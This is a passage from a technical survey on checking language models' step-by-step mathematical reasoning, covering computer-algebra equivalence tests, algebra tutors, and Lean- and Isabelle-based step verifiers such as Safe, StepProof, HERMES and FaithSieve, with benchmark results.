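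The certified problems helped more when a small model learned to write proofs with numbered citations. On new problems of the same kind, 63% of its answers were correct and cited sufficient premises, compared with 30% after training on ordinary generated problems. For problems with at least 16 mandatory steps, the figures were 24% and 2%. The advantage did not carry over to FLD×2, where the figures were 17% and 20%. The test ignores the steps between the premises and the answer, so it measures whether the model chose the right premises, not whether its deductions were valid.

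These experiments used the certificates to choose problems. A trainer could also use them to label steps, which would add some information about progress to the solver's check of validity. A mandatory step certainly matters, but an avoidable one may still be useful. In the example with 42 proofs, every proof needs five steps, but no particular step is mandatory. The method also doesn't yet cover proofs by cases or proofs that introduce temporary assumptions, so it can't handle the last step of the running example, which splits "x − 2 = 0 or x − 3 = 0" into two cases.

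## Working one equation at a time and checking each change

An equation step applies one operation to an equation or an expression to get the next line. For example, subtracting 7 from both sides of 2x + 7 = −5 gives 2x = −12, and factoring x² − 5x + 6 gives (x − 2)(x − 3). These steps need less translation than deductions in prose because the formulas are already close to what a computer algebra system accepts as input. A computer algebra system manipulates formulas exactly instead of using rounded decimals. Much of the research below uses SymPy, a free system written in Python.

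### Four ways to check a change

A program can test whether two expressions are equal by subtracting one from the other and simplifying. For the correct factoring in the running example, x² − 5x + 6 − (x − 2)(x − 3) simplifies to 0. For the flawed one, x² − 5x + 6 − (x − 1)(x − 6) simplifies to 2x. This test always works for polynomials, because multiplying them out and collecting terms gives a unique form. It is less dependable for formulas with roots, logarithms or trigonometric functions, where a program may fail to simplify the difference to 0 even though the expressions are equal.

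A program can also check a step by substituting numbers for x. Trying x = 2 shows that the flawed factoring is wrong, but both expressions equal 6 at x = 0, so a checker that tried only 0 would miss the error. Two different polynomials of degree two or less can agree at no more than two values of x, so exact tests at three different values are enough to show whether the expressions here are equal. For most other functions, agreement at a few points is evidence of equality but not proof.

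The third approach compares the change with a list of named rules. *Feedback services for stepwise exercises* (Heeren and Jeuring, 2014) describes software that does this for tutoring systems. If a student rewrites x² − 4x + 3 = 0 as (x − 3)(x − 1) = 0, the software reports that the step is correct but the exercise is unfinished, and names the rule as `nice-factors (-3,-1)`. If the student writes (x − 4)(x − 1) = 0, it reports an error. It also has a list of "buggy" rules for common mistakes, such as rewriting (x + 2)² as x² + 2².

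Lean offers a fourth check with `calc`, its format for chains of equations and other relations. The writer gives each link its own short proof, as Avigad and colleagues do in their calculation with eigenvectors. The running example takes three links:

```lean
example (x : ℝ) : x ^ 2 - 5 * x + 6 = 0 ↔ x = 2 ∨ x = 3 := by
  calc
    x ^ 2 - 5 * x + 6 = 0 ↔ (x - 2) * (x - 3) = 0 := by
      rw [show x ^ 2 - 5 * x + 6 = (x - 2) * (x - 3) by ring]
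    _ ↔ x - 2 = 0 ∨ x - 3 = 0 := mul_eq_zero
    _ ↔ x = 2 ∨ x = 3 := by rw [sub_eq_zero, sub_eq_zero]
```

The underscore stands for the right side of the previous link. The symbol `↔` means "if and only if", so this version proves more than the earlier Lean proof, which showed only that every solution is 2 or 3. The tactic `ring` proves the factoring by putting both sides into a standard form. If the second expression were (x − 1)(x − 6), `ring` would fail and Lean would report the error at the first link.

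### Equal expressions and equivalent equations

Two expressions are equal if they have the same value for every x, while two equations are equivalent if they have the same solutions. For example, 2x = 4 and x = 2 are equivalent, but moving all the terms to the left side gives 2x − 4 and x − 2, which are not equal. A checker that tested whether the difference between these expressions simplified to zero would reject this correct step.

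The opposite error can happen too. The equation x²/x = 0 has no solution, because the left side is undefined at x = 0. SymPy automatically simplifies x²/x to x, which turns the equation into x = 0 and adds a solution.

Several ordinary operations change the solutions unless some condition holds.

| Operation | Before | After | Effect | Condition that prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square both sides | √(x + 2) = x | x + 2 = x² | adds −1 | x ≥ 0 |
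| Multiply by x | x = 2 | x² = 2x | adds 0 | x ≠ 0 |
| Divide by x | x² = 2x | x = 2 | loses 0 | x ≠ 0 |
| Take the positive root | x² = 4 | x = 2 | loses −2 | x ≥ 0 |

The first two operations are still valid deductions, but the last two are invalid unless their conditions hold. Substituting the answers into the original equation catches added solutions but not lost ones. In the first row, x = −1 fails because √1 is 1. In the third row, x = 2 passes, and the test doesn't show that 0 is missing.

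This limits methods that check only the end of a solution. *SymCode* (Bagheri Nezhad, Li and Agrawal, 2025) has a language model write its whole solution as a SymPy script that substitutes the answers back and discards those that fail. A second version also lets the model debug its script. With that version, GPT-5-nano solved 80% of the problems in OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, nearly 12 percentage points more than with the best prose method. But the model writes the tests itself, and the researchers warn that a script can pass because its tests are weak.

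### Which conditions the checker keeps

Whether a step is correct depends on which numbers x may stand for. Over the real numbers, x³ = 1 is equivalent to x = 1, but over the complex numbers x³ = 1 has two more solutions. *The mathematics of equivalence reasoning*, from the online assessment system STACK, lists this among the choices a checker has to make. STACK checks students' algebra line by line. A checker must also decide how to treat repeated solutions. The equations (x − 2)² = 0 and x = 2 have the same solution, but it counts twice in the first, so STACK has a separate symbol for equations that differ only in how often their roots repeat.

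STACK deals with most side conditions by forbidding the operations that need them. According to STACK's *Equivalence reasoning input*, students may not take square roots of both sides or cancel terms that may be zero. A teacher can relax this by declaring all variables positive, so that x² = 4 and x = 2 count as equivalent.

A more permissive method accepts the operation and records what remains to be checked. *Beyond the Answer Key* (Mazdarani and Toxtli, 2026) uses this method in a program that labels worked solutions of linear equations. The program accepts a step if it leaves the solutions unchanged. It also accepts a step that may add solutions, such as squaring, provided the writer later tests every candidate in the original equation and discards the false ones. A step is invalid if it contains an arithmetic error, drops a solution, adds an unsupported restriction or leaves a required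 test undone.

Under this rule, a step's label can depend on the text after it. Squaring √(x + 2) = x is acceptable if the writer then tests 2 and −1, but invalid if the writer stops at "x = 2 or x = −1". A system that rewards each step as the model writes it would have to delay labeling the squaring, or accept it as a deduction and reject the later step that gives both candidates as solutions.

The answer to the running example, "x = 2 or x = 3", joins two equations with "or", so a checker that stores each line as a left side and a right side can't represent it. STACK therefore also accepts logical combinations of equations. In an example from STACK's *Equivalence reasoning*, a student goes from x² − 4x − 5 = 0 to (x + 1)(x − 5) = 0 and then to "x=-1 or x=5". The student has to type the "or". An answer such as "x=1 and x=2" would be wrong because no number equals both.

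### What algebra tutors add

Checking for equivalence doesn't limit the size of a step. A student could go from x² − 4x − 5 = 0 straight to "x = −1 or x = 5", and STACK would accept this. STACK's *Getting started with equivalence reasoning* acknowledges that this is unsatisfactory and that a step "appears to be very hard to define". Teachers can set a minimum number of lines or search for a particular expression, such as the factored form. The system is meant for a narrow range of algebra, mainly polynomials in one variable, very simple inequalities and simple simultaneous equations.

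Heeren and Jeuring's software defines a step more precisely because it stores rules and a strategy for each type of exercise. The strategy describes the orders in which an expert might apply the rules. For x² − 4x + 3 = 0, it allows factoring or the quadratic formula as the next step, but ranks factoring first. The software can therefore measure progress by estimating how many steps remain, which an equivalence test can't do. But the estimate is based on the stored strategy, so it is a poor guide to how hard a language model would find the remaining steps.

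The two kinds of check can also disagree. The code documented in Hackage's *Ideas.Service.Diagnose* has nine possible diagnoses, including separate ones for a step that the strategy expects, a detour, a correct step, a known mistake and a line that is not equivalent to the last. *A Domain Reasoner*, by Lodder, Heeren and Jeuring, gives an example from a logic tutor in which a line passes the equivalence test even though the student probably made a mistake. The student has to rewrite ¬((q → p) ∧ p) ∧ q, where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and", and moves the "not" inside the brackets to get (¬(q → p) ∧ ¬p) ∧ q.

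The rule for moving "not" inside changes "and" to "or", but the student kept the "and". By coincidence, both formulas are true exactly when q is true and p is false, so an equivalence checker accepts the line. The tutor reports that the line is equivalent but that it can't identify the rule used, since the student may have combined several steps or misapplied one. A trainer who wants to reward sound methods needs the rule check here, but that check would also leave many correct shortcuts unexplained.

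### When computer algebra misjudges equal formulas

Heeren and Jeuring note that even simple answers are harder to check with computer algebra than they look, because of how each system defines equality. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with `math-verify`, a current and widely used checker based on SymPy. They compared final answers, but a step checker has to make the same kind of comparison on every line.

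In one example, the checker treats the reference answer −4ni and the model's answer −4in as different, where i is the imaginary unit. In another, both answers give the same infinite product, but one uses n as the counting variable and the other uses m, and the reference answer starts with a few words of text. In the third, the answers give the same probability formula and differ only in how the fractions and factors are arranged.

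The researchers blame SymPy for all three. But SymPy normally recognizes that n · i and i · n are equal, so that error probably came from converting typeset formulas into SymPy's format. If so, writing each step directly in SymPy would avoid some of these errors.

The team then collected cases in which `math-verify` and OpenAI's o3, a language model used as a judge, gave different verdicts. In half of the original sample only `math-verify` had marked the answers as equivalent, and in the other half only o3 had. Human annotators agreed with each other on 168 cases, and sided with o3 in 94.05% of them and with `math-verify` in 5.95%. The published scores imply that, among these, `math-verify` had rejected 70 equivalent answers and accepted 88 that were not equivalent. Because the sample contains only disagreements, these percentages don't show how often either checker is wrong on ordinary answers.

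The choice of checker had a large effect on training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers are complex objects, such as matrices and piecewise functions, and measured its average score across several benchmarks.

| Checker that supplied the reward | Agreement with humans on the 168 cases | Average score after training |
|---|---|---|
| No training | | 13.31 |
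| `math-verify` | 5.95% | 16.30 |
| general-verifier, a small model trained to compare answers | 82.74% | 9.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a general language model | 95.24% | 31.80 |

Training with general-verifier made the model worse, even though that checker did far better than `math-verify` on the disputed cases. On a dataset with mostly numerical answers, the three checkers led to similar scores, between 28.67 and 30.45. A computer algebra check may therefore be adequate for simple equations but poor for complicated ones.

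A language model's judgements of equality can also contradict one another. When GPT-OSS-120B compared eight answers in pairs, it sometimes judged one answer equal to a second and the second equal to a third, but not the first equal to the third. A model checking a derivation could therefore approve every step in a chain of equalities and still reject the conclusion that the first expression equals the last. The researchers had to add a procedure to repair these conflicts before they could count votes.

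### Generating derivations one operation at a time

A program can build a derivation from known operations and get correct labels as it goes, instead of checking steps that a model has written. Meadows and Freitas (2021), in *Similarity-based equational inference in physics*, made an early attempt by hand. They rederived one published equation from condensed-matter physics without skipping any steps and recorded the SymPy operation behind each line, such as "divide RHS by 2". Their derivation had 368 equations, while the one in the published paper was brief. When they hid one equation at a time, their search program reconstructed 56.2% of them from the equations on either side.

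*A Symbolic Framework for Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning and Generalisation with Transformers* (Meadows, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) automates the process. Its program starts with a random equation, such as Q(x) = log x. It then chooses one of 18 operations, an earlier equation to apply it to, and a second input if the operation needs one. SymPy computes the new equation, and the program stores it with a note of the operation and the inputs, so each step comes with its context, claim and licence. The program repeats this until the derivation is long enough.

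The researchers tested language models by replacing the last equation in half of the derivations and asking the models whether each derivation was coherent. They made the replacement by applying a different operation, or the same operation to different inputs, so it often followed correctly from the earlier equations, but not by the operation in the note. The task tests whether the last equation matches that note, so a model that judged only whether the equation was true could fail.

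The researchers then altered the test examples in ways that should not affect a model that had learned the operations. The table gives the share of correct verdicts, averaged over derivations of two to four steps. The first row is the average for five small models trained on this task, all related to BERT, an early language model. GPT-4 had only a few examples in its prompt.

| Model | Original | Variables renamed | Sides of each equation swapped | Final operation replaced |
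|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-type models | 79.4% | 71.7% | 71.5% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4 | 77.8% | 78.0% | 75.7% | 52.2% |

GPT-4 did well with new names and swapped sides. The researchers attribute its low score in the last column to the prompt, whose examples covered a different operation. The largest drop came in a simpler test, where a model had to recognize whether one expression was the integral of another. When the researchers wrote the same expressions as equations, one small model's F1 score (a measure that combines missed and false detections) fell from 97.2 to 17.0, and its accuracy from 97.1% to 54.2%, little better than guessing.

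In a second study, *Controlling Equational Reasoning in Large Language Models with Prompt Interventions*, Meadows, Valentino and Freitas (2023) had models write the derivations themselves. They generated 30,000 derivations with a faster version of the program, trained FLAN-T5-Large (770 million parameters) on part of the set, and compared it with GPT-4. Human raters judged 50 derivations per model under each condition and allowed skipped steps. Both models got 98% right on ordinary problems. When the sides of the given equations were swapped, GPT-4 got 92% right and FLAN-T5-Large got 62%. GPT-4's score fell most, to 80%, when the prompt no longer included the results of differentiation and integration as intermediate goals.

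Automatic scores based on overlap with the generated derivation ranked the two models in the opposite order, even on the swapped equations. Comparing a model's lines with a reference solution is therefore a poor substitute for checking each change, because a wrong line can closely resemble the reference and a correct one can look very different.

### Judging and rewarding equation steps

There is little evidence on process supervision with equation steps. The closest recent studies either train verifiers on very simple algebra or train a solver without checking each step for equivalence.

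Mazdarani and Toxtli tested verifiers on equations of the form ax + b = cx + d. For each equation, their program wrote a standard solution and an unusual one. The standard solution of 4x + 7 = 2x − 5 subtracts 2x and then 7 from both sides, then divides by 2 to get x = −6. One unusual solution first doubles both sides to get 8x + 14 = 4x − 10. Others square both sides or multiply them by an expression containing x, then test the candidate values of x. The program also made flawed copies of each solution, some of which still ended with the correct answer.

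Three open models read the solutions and reported whether each was valid and where the first error was.

| Model | Valid standard solutions accepted | Valid unusual solutions accepted | First error correctly reported in unusual solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 98.3% | 24.4% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.9% | 16.1% | 14.4% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 92.2% | 14.7% | 19.8% |

The last column includes valid solutions, for which the correct report was no error. GPT-OSS rejected about 76% of the valid unusual solutions and 72% of the flawed ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished between them. Mazdarani and Toxtli conclude that the models recognize familiar solutions instead of checking each change. Step size may also have contributed, since the unusual solution above combines two subtractions in one line, going from 8x + 14 = 4x − 10 to 4x = −24. All three models are small by current standards,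 so the results may not apply to stronger ones.

Training on the program's exact labels helped in some cases. After training on solutions with explanations written by a larger model, GPT-OSS accepted 94.7% of the valid unusual solutions. But it rejected only 56.7% of the flawed ones that ended with the correct answer, down from 72.0%. The same training made Qwen3-14B accept nearly everything, including 89% of those flawed solutions. Qwen3-14B did much better after training on the program's own explanations, with a majority vote over seven readings, and correctly reported the first error in 81.7% of the unusual solutions.

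*Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (O'Keeffe, 2026) trains a small neural network to solve equations by rewarding each operation it chooses. SymPy carries out the operation, so the network can't make algebra mistakes. The reward is the drop in the equation's complexity, which is the number of parts in the formula plus the number of links between them. By this count, x² − 5x + 6 scores 15 and (x − 2)(x − 3) scores 13, so factoring would earn 2. The incorrect factoring (x − 1)(x − 6) also scores 13, so it would earn the same reward. This would make the reward unsafe for a language model that writes its own equations, because it measures a kind of progress without checking that the algebra is correct.

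O'Keeffe's system requires one root to pass substitution at the end. It blocks division by a factor that is zero at a root, but doesn't check whether each step preserves the solutions. For quadratics, it substitutes a new variable. In the running example, substituting x = y + 5/2 gives y² = 1/4, and taking the positive square root leads to x = 3. The attempt would count as solved even though the solution x = 2 is missing.

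The network solved 93% of a set of school equations, about the same as the best earlier system. On four harder families that need a substitution, it solved 67%, or 79% when it searched several sequences of operations. In three of those families, a one-line rule written by hand chose when to substitute at least as well as the network did.

*Sketchpad* (2026) also gives the calculation to certified procedures, but a small vision-language model copies in the inputs from the problem and earlier results. Its correctness theorem compares the intended inputs, procedures and way of combining results with those actually used. An exact calculation doesn't help if the model copied the wrong equation, as with a Lean proof of a mistranslated statement.

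## Checking an ordinary proof by formalizing each step

Several systems check a proof written in prose by splitting it into steps and having a language model translate each step into a separate formal statement. A prover then tries to prove each statement, and the system interprets the result.

### From a sentence to a verdict

The flawed proof in the running example claims that x² − 5x + 6 factors as (x − 1)(x − 6). A translator puts what the proof has already established into the assumptions and the new claim into the conclusion:

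```lean
theorem step1 (x : ℝ) (h : x ^ 2 - 5 * x + 6 = 0) :
    (x - 1) * (x - 6) = 0 := by sorry
```

The placeholder `sorry` lets Lean confirm that the statement is well formed before anyone has proved it. A prover, usually another language model, then tries to replace `sorry` with a proof. It can't succeed here because the statement is false. But a failed search alone doesn't refute a step. For that, the prover has to prove the opposite:

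```lean
theorem step1_wrong :
    ¬ ∀ x : ℝ, x ^ 2 - 5 * x + 6 = 0 → (x - 1) * (x - 6) = 0 := by
  intro h
  have h2 := h 2 (by norm_num)
  norm_num at h2
```

This theorem states that the factoring does not hold for every solution x, and the proof uses x = 2 as a counterexample. The theorem has to negate the claim that the conclusion always follows, rather than the conclusion itself. Suppose a proof goes from "x = 2 or x = 3" to "x = 2". A prover can't show that x ≠ 2, because x might be 2, but it can show that x = 2 doesn't always follow, because x might be 3.

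### Safe: four outcomes and one score

Safe, a system by Liu and colleagues, checks finished solutions. A language model splits each solution into steps, guided by examples from PRM800K. If its output is unusable, Safe splits the solution at periods and line breaks, which can cut a decimal number in two. GPT-4o then either translates each step into Lean or marks it as needing no verification, but its instructions require it to translate every numerical calculation. GPT-4o has three attempts to write a statement that Lean accepts, and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 has 16 to prove it.

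Each step ends in one of four states:

- nothing to verify, as with a repetition or a summary
- failed formalization
- formalized and proved
- formalized but not proved

Safe never tries to prove the opposite of a step, so none of these states means that the step is wrong.

Some of the translations go well beyond arithmetic. One problem is to find where 1 / (|x² + 3x − 4| + |x² + 9x + 20|) is undefined, and the prover confirmed the solution's claim that the denominator is zero if and only if x + 4 = 0. Other translations leave the main inference unchecked. In another problem, a shirt costs $14.40 at 60% off, and the solution gives $36 as the original price. The Lean statement assumes that the sale price is 0.4 times the original, so the proof confirms the calculation but not the reading of "60% off".

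Liu and colleagues ran the checker on Llama 3.1's solutions to 500 problems from the MATH dataset. The shares below are calculated from their counts.

| Outcome | Steps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Formalized and proved | 25,017 | 57.3% |
| Formalized but not proved | 5,792 | 13.3% |
| Nothing to verify, or failed formalization | 12,843 | 29.4% |

The reported share of steps formalized is 72.2%, but the reported counts give 70.6%. The checker can reach a verdict on a step only by proving it, so it covers 57% of steps. That figure also depends on how accurately the steps were translated into formal statements. GPT-4o-mini compared each formal statement with the original step and rated 80.9% as good matches and 18.6% as poor ones.

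A step's state is also a weak indicator of whether the whole solution is correct. The final answer was correct for 56.7% of the proved steps and 40.4% of the unproved ones. A solution with a proved step may contain an error elsewhere, and an unproved step may be valid.

Safe therefore combines the states into one score for each solution, using an LSTM, a small neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time. Its input is only the states, such as "proved, proved, nothing to verify, not proved", without the text. Liu and colleagues trained it to predict from this evidence about validity whether the final answer is correct, and found that about 2,000 solutions were enough. They acknowledge that Safe gives no precise reward for each step. Safe then takes a weighted product of this score and an ordinary PRM's score, so a value near zero from either lowers the result.

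The next table shows accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, when each method chose among five solutions. An outcome reward model scores a solution as a whole instead of step by step.

| Method | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, no choice | 49.1% | 26.1% | 76.9% | 40.8% |
| Majority vote | 50.5% | 24.8% | 78.9% | 39.3% |
| Lean states alone | 55.1% | 33.0% | 78.9% | 48.2% |
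| Best PRM alone | 58.1% | 34.7% | 79.8% | 49.7% |
| Best PRM with an outcome reward model | 59.6% | 35.6% | 79.8% | 50.1% |
| Safe | 60.0% | 36.3% | 80.4% | 52.4% |
| At least one of the five correct | 70.8% | 48.9% | 87.8% | 62.6% |

The Lean states are informative, since scoring answers by them beat a majority vote for three of the four models and matched it for GPT-4o. But combining any two different scorers tends to help, and Safe beat a combination of a PRM and an outcome reward model by 2.3 points for DeepSeek-Math and only 0.4 to 0.7 points for the other three models.

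Checking one step took an average of 1.02 translations and 6.97 proof attempts. Liu and colleagues estimate that, with a lower limit on proof attempts, Safe needs four to eight times as many model calls as a PRM. For Llama 3, they suggest that it may be better to use the computation to generate more solutions and score them with a less compute-intensive method. Running the formal checker only while preparing training labels, as *LeanPRM* does, also limits the computation.

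### StepProof: one sentence at a time

Hu, Grechuk and colleagues (2025), in *StepProof*, use Isabelle, an older proof assistant, and treat every sentence as a claim to prove. Their example shows that √((x − 1)²) + |x − 2| = 1 when x is between 1 and 2. The first sentence says that √((x − 1)²) = x − 1 because x > 1. The model turns it into one line of Isabelle with the claim and a short proof:

```isabelle
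have h2: "sqrt((x - 1)^2) = x - 1" using h0 by simp
```

Here `h0` is the assumption that 1 < x. If Isabelle accepts the line, later sentences can use `h2`. If it doesn't, the model retries that sentence without redoing the earlier ones. A user can also put a sentence on hold, temporarily treating it as true. At the end, Isabelle checks the assembled proof.

Safe gives each step to a separate prover, whereas StepProof's model writes the claim and its proof together. In experiments with Llama 3 8B, StepProof verified 6.1% of GSM8K solutions on the first attempt when it worked sentence by sentence, and 5.3% when it translated whole solutions. With up to ten retries for each failed step, the sentence-by-sentence share rose to 27.9%.

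These were GSM8K's reference solutions, which Hu and colleagues take to be correct, so nearly every failure was a failure of the checker. After the retries, 50.5% of the solutions still had no verified steps.

Hu and colleagues put much of the blame on sentences that make no claim Isabelle can check. One solution from MATH includes the remark "Make sure you see why this is the case." The same solution multiplies a congruence by 7 before explaining why 7 has an inverse modulo 50, which the step needs. The researchers deleted such remarks and reordered such explanations in 100 number theory solutions, which raised the share of fully verified solutions from 6% to 12%. This method is reasonable for preparing a proof to be checked, but an evaluator who edits a model's solution is no longer judging what the model wrote.

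### HERMES: checking during the reasoning

Safe's verdicts come too late to change the solution. *HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the model a tool it can call while it reasons. The model selects the critical steps and submits each with its context. A specialised model tries up to four times to translate the step into Lean, and Lean must accept the resulting statement. A model then translates the statement back into English so that the reasoning model can check whether the meaning has changed.

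The prover works on the statement and its negation in parallel, with four attempts by default. The tool reports that the step is correct or incorrect, or that verification failed. If verification failed, the model may continue cautiously or try another approach. HERMES also stores every proved step and adds the three most relevant ones to the assumptions of the next statement.

The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V3.2. In the third row, Ospanov and colleagues replaced Safe's translator and prover with the ones in HERMES.

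| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | CollegeMath | HARDMath2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, no checks | 95.8% | 50.0% | 79.8% | 25.6% |
| Best of five, chosen by Safe | 96.2% | 56.7% | 80.0% | 28.9% |
| Best of five, chosen by the updated Safe | 96.6% | 60.0% | 80.1% | 30.3% |
| One solution with HERMES | 98.4% | 70.0% | 83.3% | 33.6% |

The improvement of up to 40% that Ospanov and colleagues report is relative. It comes from AIME, a competition with 30 problems, where the score rose from 50% to 70%, or six more problems. HERMES also beat the updated Safe on all four sets. Better components changed Safe's scores very little, so much of the gain probably comes from telling the model about an error while it can still fix it. We can't be sure from this comparison, because HERMES also adds the negation, the back-translation and the store of proved steps.

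Translation was a serious bottleneck. With four proof attempts per step, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 16.6% of HARDMath2 when it had one attempt at each translation and 30.3% when it had four. Increasing proof attempts from one to four helped less, raising the score from 23.7% to 30.3% with four attempts at each translation.

Human reviewers judged 86% of sampled translations to be faithful on MATH-500 and 80% on AIME. Ospanov and colleagues also report "coverage" of 87% and 76%, which is the share of formalized steps that the prover could prove. It excludes steps that the translator couldn't formalize or that the model never submitted.

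HERMES uses about as many reasoning tokens as a single unchecked solution, and between a sixth and a quarter as many as best-of-five selection. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, choosing among 20 or more solutions scored slightly higher than HERMES on one benchmark but used roughly 28 times as many tokens.

### Two ways a correct Lean proof can mislead

Wang and colleagues built FaithSieve to find the first error in a written proof. They designed it to address two dangers, which they call locality mismatch and semantic mismatch.

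The first danger is that the prover may find its own route past a mistake. Suppose a proof goes from statement a to b and then to c:

- a: x² − 5x + 6 = 0
- b: (x − 1)(x − 6) = 0
- c: x = 2 or x = 3

Lean can prove that a implies c, because the conclusion is right. But a doesn't imply b, since x = 2 satisfies a but not b, and b doesn't imply c, since x = 1 satisfies b but not c. If the system treats the whole passage as one step and checks only that a implies c, it accepts two invalid inferences.

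The second danger is an unfaithful translation. Suppose a proof goes from x² = 9 to x = 3, which is invalid because x might be −3. If the translator reverses the implication to "if x = 3, then x² = 9", Lean can prove it, and the invalid step looks correct. A mistranslation can also make a correct step look wrong. For example, x² = 2x implies x = 2 when x ≠ 0. If the translation omits that condition, the statement is false, and a prover can refute it with x = 0.

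### FaithSieve's tree of proof states

To avoid the first danger, FaithSieve breaks each written step into smaller inferences. It tells the model to keep every equation, condition and case as written, including mistakes, and to preserve words such as "only" and "unique". It also checks for changes that make the argument seem better than it was.

The model then arranges the inferences in a tree modelled on Lean's proof states. Each node is a pair (Γ, G), where Γ is the set of facts available at that point and G is the current goal. Each edge is one inference, which Wang and colleagues call an EdgeUnit. In the correct proof of the running example, factoring adds (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 to Γ, and the zero-product rule adds "x − 2 = 0 or x − 3 = 0". A case split then creates two branches with the same goal, one with x − 2 = 0 in Γ and the other with x − 3 = 0.

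The olympiad proofs in the experiments averaged 15.6 such edges. Running Lean on all of them would take a lot of computation, so a language model first gives each edge a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The system takes the earliest edge that scores above 0.6 and reviews it together with up to six edges before it, because an error may become visible only in a later step. The search selected 1,720 of 5,458 edges for closer checking.

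The next stage turns each selected edge into one or more obligations, which are explicit claims to check. The type of inference determines the form of the obligation. These are the main types, with examples close to the running one:

| Type | What must hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Derived fact | The new fact follows from Γ | x² − 5x + 6 = 0 implies (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 |
| Rewrite | The calculation is valid | x² − 5x + 6 = (x − 2)(x − 3) |
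| Goal reduction | The new goal is enough to prove the old one | Proving x = 2 would prove "x = 2 or x = 3" |
| Case split | The cases cover every possibility | x − 2 = 0 or x − 3 = 0 |
| Branch elimination | A discarded case is impossible | If x > 2, the case x = 2 can't occur |
| Witness | A chosen object has the required property | 2 solves the equation |

An edge that both states a new fact and changes the goal produces two obligations. The system first checks that the fact follows from Γ, and then that the new goal, given the fact, is enough to prove the old one. Without the first check, the proof could use an unproved claim to justify changing the goal.

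Lean checks each edge assuming the facts claimed before it, including false ones. After the bad factoring in the flawed proof, those facts contain a contradiction, from which Lean could prove any later claim. This matters little if a system only needs to find the first error, but FaithSieve's verdicts on later steps would make poor labels.

### The faithfulness score

A simple numerical claim such as 1² + 2² = 7 goes to SymPy. For every other obligation, a model writes a Lean statement and revises it until Lean accepts it. Another model call compares the statement with the obligation and computes a score:

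S_faith = √(S_prem · S_conc) · S_hol

S_prem measures how well the Lean statement preserves the premises, and S_conc does the same for the conclusion. The checker lists the parts of the original premises, finds the closest match for each in the Lean statement, and rates the match:

- 1 for the same meaning
- 0.75 for a harmless difference in notation
- 0.5 if a side condition or part of the scope is missing
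- 0.25 if the claim has changed but uses related symbols
- 0 if the part is missing, contradicted or in the wrong role

S_prem is the average of these ratings, and S_conc is the corresponding average for the conclusion. The square root of their product is zero if either is zero, so perfect premises can't make up for a completely wrong conclusion.

S_hol is the average of five further ratings, which cover whether the statement checks the same inference, is about the same objects, keeps the direction of implication, keeps premises and conclusions in their roles, and is not a trivial or empty theorem. The statement passes only if the total and the most important individual ratings exceed a threshold. If it fails, the translator receives a report of the differences and tries again.

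Suppose a proof goes from x² = 2x to x = 2, with x real and x ≠ 0, but the Lean statement of this step omits x ≠ 0. The statement keeps two of the three premises, so S_prem = (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 ≈ 0.67, and S_conc = 1. If the checker gives 0.5 for "same inference" and 1 for the other four aspects, then S_hol = 0.9 and the final score is √0.67 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73.

The formula is less sensitive to the opposite mistake, where the translator adds an assumption. Suppose a step is invalid because the written proof never states that x ≠ 0, and the translator adds that condition. Every part of the original still has an exact match, so S_prem and S_conc are both 1. Only S_hol can lower the score, and none of its five aspects is specifically about added assumptions.

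### When a failed proof counts

FaithSieve sends a statement to Lean's prover only after its translation passes the faithfulness test. The prover tries to prove the claim if the suspicion score is low, and tries to prove the negation or find a counterexample if the score is high. The obligation passes if the prover proves the claim and is refuted if it proves the opposite. The result is inconclusive if the search reaches its ten-minute limit or the translation never passes the faithfulness test. VeriCoT, by contrast, fails a whole chain if it can't find support for one step.

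In one refuted step, a proof derived 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14, then concluded that a = 4/3. Lean proved that a ≠ 4/3. Wang and colleagues give the correct value as 4/5, but doubling the second equation and adding it to the first gives 30a = 48, so a = 8/5. The Lean theorem is still correct, because it states only that a ≠ 4/3.

Finally, FaithSieve maps the results back to the original steps and returns the earliest step with reliable evidence against it. If no step has such evidence, a language model reads all the evidence and either accepts the proof or names a risky step. So FaithSieve's answer sometimes depends on the model's judgement rather than on Lean.

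### How well FaithSieve finds the first error

Wang and colleagues tested FaithSieve on 350 olympiad-level proofs in algebra and number theory, 197 of which contained an error. GPT-4o wrote the proofs, and doctoral students in mathematics marked the first wrong step. An answer counts as exactly right if it accepts a correct proof or identifies the first wrong step in an incorrect one. The team also tested the system with parts removed, reusing stored intermediate results where possible.

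| Version | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct judging of the whole proof | 72.29% | 53.71% |
| Tree of proof states, no separate review of edges | 75.71% | 65.71% |
| Review of single edges by a model, no formal checks | 73.43% | 71.14% |
| Formal checks without the local units | 60.86% | 62.29% |
| Formal checks with the faithfulness test off or relaxed | 70.86% | 70.86% |
| Full system | 81.43% | 74.00% |

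Lean helped GPT-5.4 only when both safeguards were in place. Without the local units, accuracy fell more than 11 points below direct judging. Without a strict faithfulness test, accuracy was slightly lower than with no formal checks. Most of the smaller model's gain came from breaking up the proof, which raised its score from 53.71% to 71.14% before any formal check. Formal checks then added only 2.9 points, compared with 8.0 for GPT-5.4.

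Much of GPT-5.4's gain came from accepting more correct proofs. It rejected 33 of the 153 correct proofs when judging directly, while FaithSieve rejected 14. Each accepted 8 of the 197 wrong proofs. In 43 of its 65 remaining mistakes, FaithSieve correctly rejected the proof but identified the wrong step as the error.

The second test used 200 proofs of university textbook problems. FaithSieve was exactly right on 84.5% of them, compared with 75.0% for direct judging. Taking five direct judgements and using two critics with an adjudicator each reached 76.0%. FaithSieve's advantage over each of these two methods has a 95% confidence interval of 2.5 to 14.5 points. FaithSieve was right on all 40 linear algebra proofs but only 60% of the 30 in convex analysis.

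### Human audits and cost

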